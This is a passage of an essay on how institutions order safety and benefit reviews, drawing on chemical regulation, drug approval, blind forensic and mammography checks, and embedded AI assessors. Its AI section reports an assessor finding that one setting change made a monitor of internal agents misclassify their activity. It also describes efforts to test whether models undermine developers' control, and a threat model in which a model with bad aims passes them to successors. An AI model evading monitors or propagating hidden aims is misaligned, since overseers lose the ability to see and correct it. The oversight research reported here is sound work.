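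| Outside assessors inside the company | Unseen problems before the safety gate | Staff time, and dependence on the company's permission |

### Assessing risk without counting cost

Suppose a factory solvent causes liver tumours in rats. Scientists ask whether it could do the same in people, how the risk rises with the dose, and how much of it workers breathe in. They combine the answers into an estimate, perhaps three extra cancers per 10,000 workers. Officials then decide whether to ban the solvent, require masks or do nothing, and they consider the price of a substitute only at this stage.

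The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) made this division standard in the United States. It called the scientists' part risk assessment and the officials' part risk management. It recommended that agencies keep the two distinct so that policy would not colour the science, but advised against a separate institution for each. Warner North later explained in the Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the remedy was a better process for making assessments within the existing institutions.

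The separation has drawbacks. By 2008 another of the Council's panels had concluded that risk assessment at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was bogged down and that the available data often did not match what officials needed to know (*Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2008). Scientists who don't know which decisions are open can spend years refining an estimate that would not change any of those decisions.

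In 2016 Congress changed chemical law to separate risk evaluation from cost. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to weigh costs when it judged whether a risk was unreasonable. In 1991 a court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail. The EPA then largely stopped trying to restrict existing chemicals under that part of the Act. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes the replacement, a three-phase process with a limit of seven years. The EPA picks priority chemicals, evaluates their risks "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", and then writes rules to control any unreasonable risk.

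In May 2026, for example, the EPA found that 1,2-dichloroethane poses an unreasonable risk in 15 of its uses. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, reports that the agency found this risk for people in workplaces but not for consumers or the environment. The agency considers costs later, when it writes the rule. It followed the same order with 1,3-butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* (2026) quotes the agency's promise to consider economic impacts when it writes that rule.

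The law forbids evaluators to use cost as a reason, but evaluators can still know a chemical's value. Every evaluator at the EPA presumably knows, for example, that industry uses 1,2-dichloroethane mainly to make vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. The affect heuristic could therefore still influence their judgment, but a court can enforce the rule by rejecting an evaluation that openly relies on cost.

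The law has produced results that its predecessor did not, including a 2024 ban on the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported. But it is slow. In mid-2026 the EPA was under a court order to finish ten evaluations by the end of the year, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). It also owed final rules on three chemicals and had to propose rules for 14.

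The Act requires the EPA to have at least 20 evaluations under way at a time. If it runs 20 and each takes three years, it finishes about seven a year. At that rate, evaluating the roughly 40,000 chemicals that American companies use would take some 6,000 years, so in practice the important step is choosing which chemicals to evaluate first. The EPA bases that choice on likely hazard and exposure, which means a harmful chemical with little commercial value can still be given priority.

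The procedure is also changing. EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025) proposed new rules for evaluations. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) warned that pending court decisions and bills in Congress could complicate that plan. The bar on considering costs is in the Act itself, so the EPA can't remove it alone, but Congress could.

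### Harm first, public interest afterwards

Article 6 of the European Union's 1992 Habitats Directive puts harm before benefit more strictly. It applies when a plan or project is likely to have a significant effect on a protected natural site. The authorities first assess the damage, without considering the project's benefits, and may approve the project at this stage only if they are sure it will not harm the site's integrity. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain.

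A project that fails can still go ahead if there is no alternative, there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and the government compensates for the lost habitat. The public interest can be economic, although fewer reasons are accepted for the rarest habitats and species.

With this order, officials consider alternatives that tend to be overlooked when the review comes late. By the time they consider the project's value, they know what damage it would do, and refusal is the default. If an AI triage tool failed its safety review, a hospital using this order would first ask whether more nurses could shorten the waits, and only then hear arguments that the tool was too useful to refuse.

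A rule that demands near-certainty makes little allowance for projects that would pollute only slightly, as a Dutch court case shows. From 2015, Dutch authorities approved farms, roads and buildings that emit nitrogen, partly because they expected future measures to reduce the pollution. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the authorities could not count on reductions that were still uncertain. The ruling threw about 18,000 projects into doubt, including many that would have added very little nitrogen.

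In 2023, the EU eased the last stage for renewable energy projects with a law that requires governments to presume these projects serve an overriding public interest. This helps wind farms that may do more good than harm, but legislators have now judged the benefit before anyone has examined the individual project.

### One joint weighing

When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, its reviewers write a structured summary that covers the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each subject, they describe the evidence and its uncertainties, then give their conclusions and reasons. They don't have to convert benefit and harm into a common unit.

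The framework can show whether a serious risk is worth taking, which a pass-or-fail benefit screen can't do. Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, is an example. Its manufacturer suspended sales in 2005 after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection, which had affected about one patient in 1,000 in the trials. The FDA let the drug return in 2006 under tight restrictions because it worked well for people whose disease could disable them.

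The framework also makes reviewers consider existing treatments, and so at least some alternatives. Its weakness is that the same reviewers see all the evidence, and a large benefit may make them more relaxed about an uncertain harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether the structured summary reduces that effect. Reviewers also weigh benefits against harms late in the process, so until then people depend on the earlier toxicity tests and trials for protection.

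### Hiding the first verdict

Forensic laboratories have a method, called linear sequential unmasking, that protects an examiner's first judgement but still lets them see everything eventually. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing anything from the suspect. Other information follows in a planned order, starting with the most objective and least suggestive.

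After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Investigators found that examiners had used circular reasoning, relying on Mayfield's prints to interpret the blurred one. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account that attributes the FBI laboratory's later focus on a linear approach partly to those findings.

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* (Mattijssen and colleagues, 2020) examines real casework in Europe in which a second examiner checked the first one's work, sometimes without knowing the conclusion. The two disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of these blind checks, compared with 12.5% of checks where the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. The higher-status examiner's conclusion was also more likely to become the final one.

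Nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so the study can't show that the blind checkers were right more often. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call it the only empirical study of verification in firearms work. They still want laboratories to abandon non-blind checks, because these create an appearance of independent agreement. In a 2023 proficiency test, one examiner wrongly matched a bullet to a gun, and a colleague who knew his conclusion agreed without further discussion.

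Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024), fingerprint experts and students compared prints after receiving different amounts of information about the case. Hiding that information made no difference. This result may be closer to benefit screening than the bullet study is, because a favourable benefit verdict, like the case information, is background to a different question, while a colleague's conclusion about a bullet answers the same question the second examiner faces.

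Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England. Two specialists read each one, and in about a third of cases the computer hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader wanted further tests for a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not.

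When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second called for further tests in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not they knew the first reader's verdict. Knowing about a colleague's all-clear therefore did not make the second reader less alert. First readers pass about 95% of women, so a colleague learns almost nothing from an all-clear. The same may be true in a benefit-first system, where every file that reaches the safety reviewers carries a favourable verdict.

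When second readers couldn't see the first reader's decision, slightly fewer women were called back (3.96% compared with 4.16%), with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Part of the difference probably came from the hospitals themselves, because first readers, who decide before the second reader does, also called back fewer women where the second reader was blind. An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found a clearer benefit. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader was blind and 76% otherwise, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

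That seven-point difference is perhaps the closest real figure to the hypothetical drop from 90% to 70% in the thousand-candidate example, but it is much smaller and concerns two people answering the same question.

Independent reviewers also create work. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered about 99,000 Dutch mammograms. Adding a blind second reader led to 612 more women being called back for further tests, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that in eight of 40 blind firearms checks at a Houston crime laboratory, the two examiners met to discuss their differences. They settled all eight without a third examiner.

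In the simplest version for a hospital or an AI company, safety reviewers write down the hazards they see and how serious each one seems before they read about the benefits. They may change their minds afterwards but have to explain why. They still need to know what the product is for, and a description of its use will often hint at its value.

### A short hazard check on everything

A quick look at every candidate before the benefit screen gives the institution some information about those it later rejects. The written statements that American pathogen policy has required since July 2026 are one example. Another is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical and requires the agency to reach a decision on each one within that time. The EPA often misses that deadline, so checking every candidate stays quick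 only if each check is short or there are many reviewers.

Suppose an institution has rejected 800 candidates for lack of benefit, and 40 of them (5%) are hazardous. A one-page checklist costs 0.1 units per candidate and flags 24 of the hazardous candidates (60%) and 76 of the safe ones (10%). Checking all 800 costs 80 units, and a full safety review of the 100 flagged candidates costs 2,000, at 20 units each.

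The institution uses 2,080 units to find 24 hazards, or about 87 units per hazard. A full review of all 800 would find all 40 hazards but take 16,000 units, or 400 per hazard. The checklist is worth using even though three-quarters of its alarms are false.

The main danger is that people will trust the form too much. In this example, sixteen hazardous candidates have forms that show no concerns, and a doctor who wants to use one of them can cite its form as evidence that it is safe. The person who fills in the form may also want the project approved. Questions about plain facts, such as whether a tool can change patient records, are harder to answer in a slanted way than a question about whether the tool is dangerous.

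### A random audit of rejected candidates

An institution can learn how many hazards its checklist misses only by giving some candidates a full review, regardless of their results on the checklist or the benefit screen.

Suppose an audit checks 80 of the 800 rejected candidates, chosen at random. At 20 units each, it uses 1,600 units, roughly a third of the 5,000 that the whole benefit-first process used in the base example. If 5% of the rejected candidates are hazardous, the audit should find about four, which scales up to an estimate of 40 among all 800.

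That estimate is very uncertain. If the audit finds four hazards, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard rate runs from about 1.4% to 12.3%, or from 11 to 98 of the 800 candidates. The true interval is slightly narrower, because the standard calculation assumes that the 80 come from a very large group, and they are a tenth of this one. If the audit finds no hazards, the rate could still be nearly 4% by the rule of three, or about 30 hazardous candidates.

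Even so, a rough answer can be useful. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the high-benefit candidates were hazardous, the audit would narrow the possible hazard rate among all 1,000 candidates from between 5% and 85% to between about 6% and 15%. It would also show that rejected candidates are hazardous less often than accepted ones, because the top of the interval for their hazard rate, 12.3%, is well below 25%. The institution could then lower its benefit bar with more confidence.

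If a larger audit of 320 rejected candidates found 16 hazards, the interval would narrow to between about 3% and 8%, but the audit would use 6,400 units, more than the original process. Auditing 80 candidates a year for four years would give similar precision if the hazard rate stayed the same.

Random audits are a poor way to prevent harm directly, since this one leaves about 36 of the 40 hazards undiscovered. An institution that mainly wants to protect people should examine the rejected candidates that someone is most likely to use anyway, such as a free chatbot. But those candidates would not be typical of the rest, so the institution can't use them to estimate the hazard rate among all rejected candidates.

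The audit can also help hide the benefit verdict from the reviewers. If they receive the 80 audited candidates mixed with the 200 that passed the screen, any given file has a 71% chance of having passed, instead of 100%. This works only if the files look alike. Teams whose projects have been turned down have little reason to write good documentation, so the institution would need to collect the safety information before announcing its decision.

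### Promises that depend on the review

None of these checks helps much if managers have already made it too expensive to refuse. The court in *Metcalf v. Daley* mentioned a remedy, which is to make the promise conditional on the review's outcome. Buyers often protect themselves like this, for example by agreeing to buy a house only if a survey finds no serious fault.

In the earlier example, a hospital approved a tool that lost it 30 units because the cancellation fee was 50. If the contract had let the hospital withdraw without penalty after a bad safety review, it would have rejected the tool and lost nothing.

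The vendor will want a higher price in return. Suppose it spends 20 units preparing each installation, and one review in ten goes badly. To recover the 20 units it loses on the refused contract, it has to charge about 2.2 units more on each of the other nine. The hospital then pays an average of 2 units per contract for the clause and avoids an average loss of 3. The vendor also has a new reason to look for hazards before it starts work, since it now bears part of the cost of failure.

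A clause like this deals with money better than with embarrassment, because officials who have praised a project for two years may still dislike refusing it, even if the contract lets them. The clause at least lets them refuse without breaking their word. It should name who decides whether the review has gone badly, because otherwise a manager who wants the project could declare that it went well.

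### Assessors inside AI companies

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Regulators of nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses already send inspectors to work on site.

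*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trials. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

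METR and Redwood Research then spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. On-site access did let them ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and request a fuller set of records.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a broader programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations are looking at different things:

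- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults are any good.
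- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are narrower than the "employee-level" access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI must approve each staff member and any extra access they request. They can study at least one model that exists only inside the company but may not publish results about it, so the public will learn nothing directly about the models that are hardest to see from outside. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

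Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought talking to staff mattered because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

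*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but insisted that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

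Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but its published terms give it no power to stop a project, so its role is advisory. It accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which partly protects its independence. People who work beside a team for months may still come to share the team's point of view, as happened in the experiments on inherited failing investments.

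Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and access to anything the assessors request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. They acknowledge that company staff have to vet and support the assessors, and that trade secrets may leak. They suggest delaying assessors' moves to competitors, much as American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

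Qualified assessors are scarce, so these projects may take people away from testing models before release. Keeping a team the size of Apollo's at each of five companies all year would take 30 people for one set of questions. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company that invites assessors also risks bad publicity that a more secretive competitor avoids.

### What earlier safety reviews cost

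The most common objection to moving safety reviews earlier is delay, and the delay can be much longer than the reviews. Suppose a safety team can complete 40 reviews a year, and an institution receives 150 proposals a year, of which 30 pass the benefit screen. The team can keep up if benefit screening comes first. If it has to review all 150, the backlog grows by 110 a year, and after one year a new proposal would wait nearly three years. Most of the proposals ahead of it would have failed the benefit screen.

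Reviews of projects that are later dropped can still be useful, because a team may revive the idea or another company may try something similar, as the history of lorcainide shows. But a review of an AI model can become outdated in months, and few institutions publish what they learn about projects they drop, so most of the value of these extra reviews is usually lost.

Reviewers may also have to judge a product's risk before anyone knows how people will use it. The EPA evaluates a chemical separately for each known use, so it could find 1,2-dichloroethane risky in 15 uses without condemning the rest. A list of uses for a general-purpose AI model would never be complete. Reviewers will block too much if they assume the worst use, but they will miss what an attacker might do if they assume the typical one. A reasonable compromise is to describe the main uses without ranking their value, test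 for a few severe misuses regardless, and review again when the use or access changes.

### The gap between internal and public models

For AI, some people worry that safety reviews before release could make the world less safe. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, argues that the crucial moment comes when a company lets a model automate AI research. If that model has bad aims, it can pass them on to its successors, and a review before a later public release may come too late to stop them. The delay also means that only one company has the best models, so outsiders have less time to understand what AI can do, study it or build defences with it.

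The post's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The author thought the model was too weak to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The author also thought that sharing a model with selected partners loses most of the benefit of a public release.

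The argument is weaker for misuse. The post concedes that once models could give real help with biological weapons, delaying release probably reduces the danger in the short term, and that a public release lets competitors use the model to speed up their own AI research, which may be the biggest drawback of releasing early. Its author is far from confident about the balance and thinks delaying release could still be worthwhile as a step towards delaying internal use.

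This objection applies mainly to reviews that happen after staff have started using the model. Suppose a safety review takes 60 days. If staff use the model throughout while the public waits for the result, the public ends up 60 days behind the company. If nobody uses the model for ordinary work until the review is over, and everyone then gets access together, the public still waits 60 days, but so does the company, and the review adds nothing to the gap.

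The post recommends something close to this: companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models nearly able to automate AI research, its author would go further and have companies release them publicly before using them for that research. Companies would lose the head start that makes a new model most valuable to them. Reviewers would also lose the evidence from internal use, although the author would prefer to gather it where less is at stake than in AI research.
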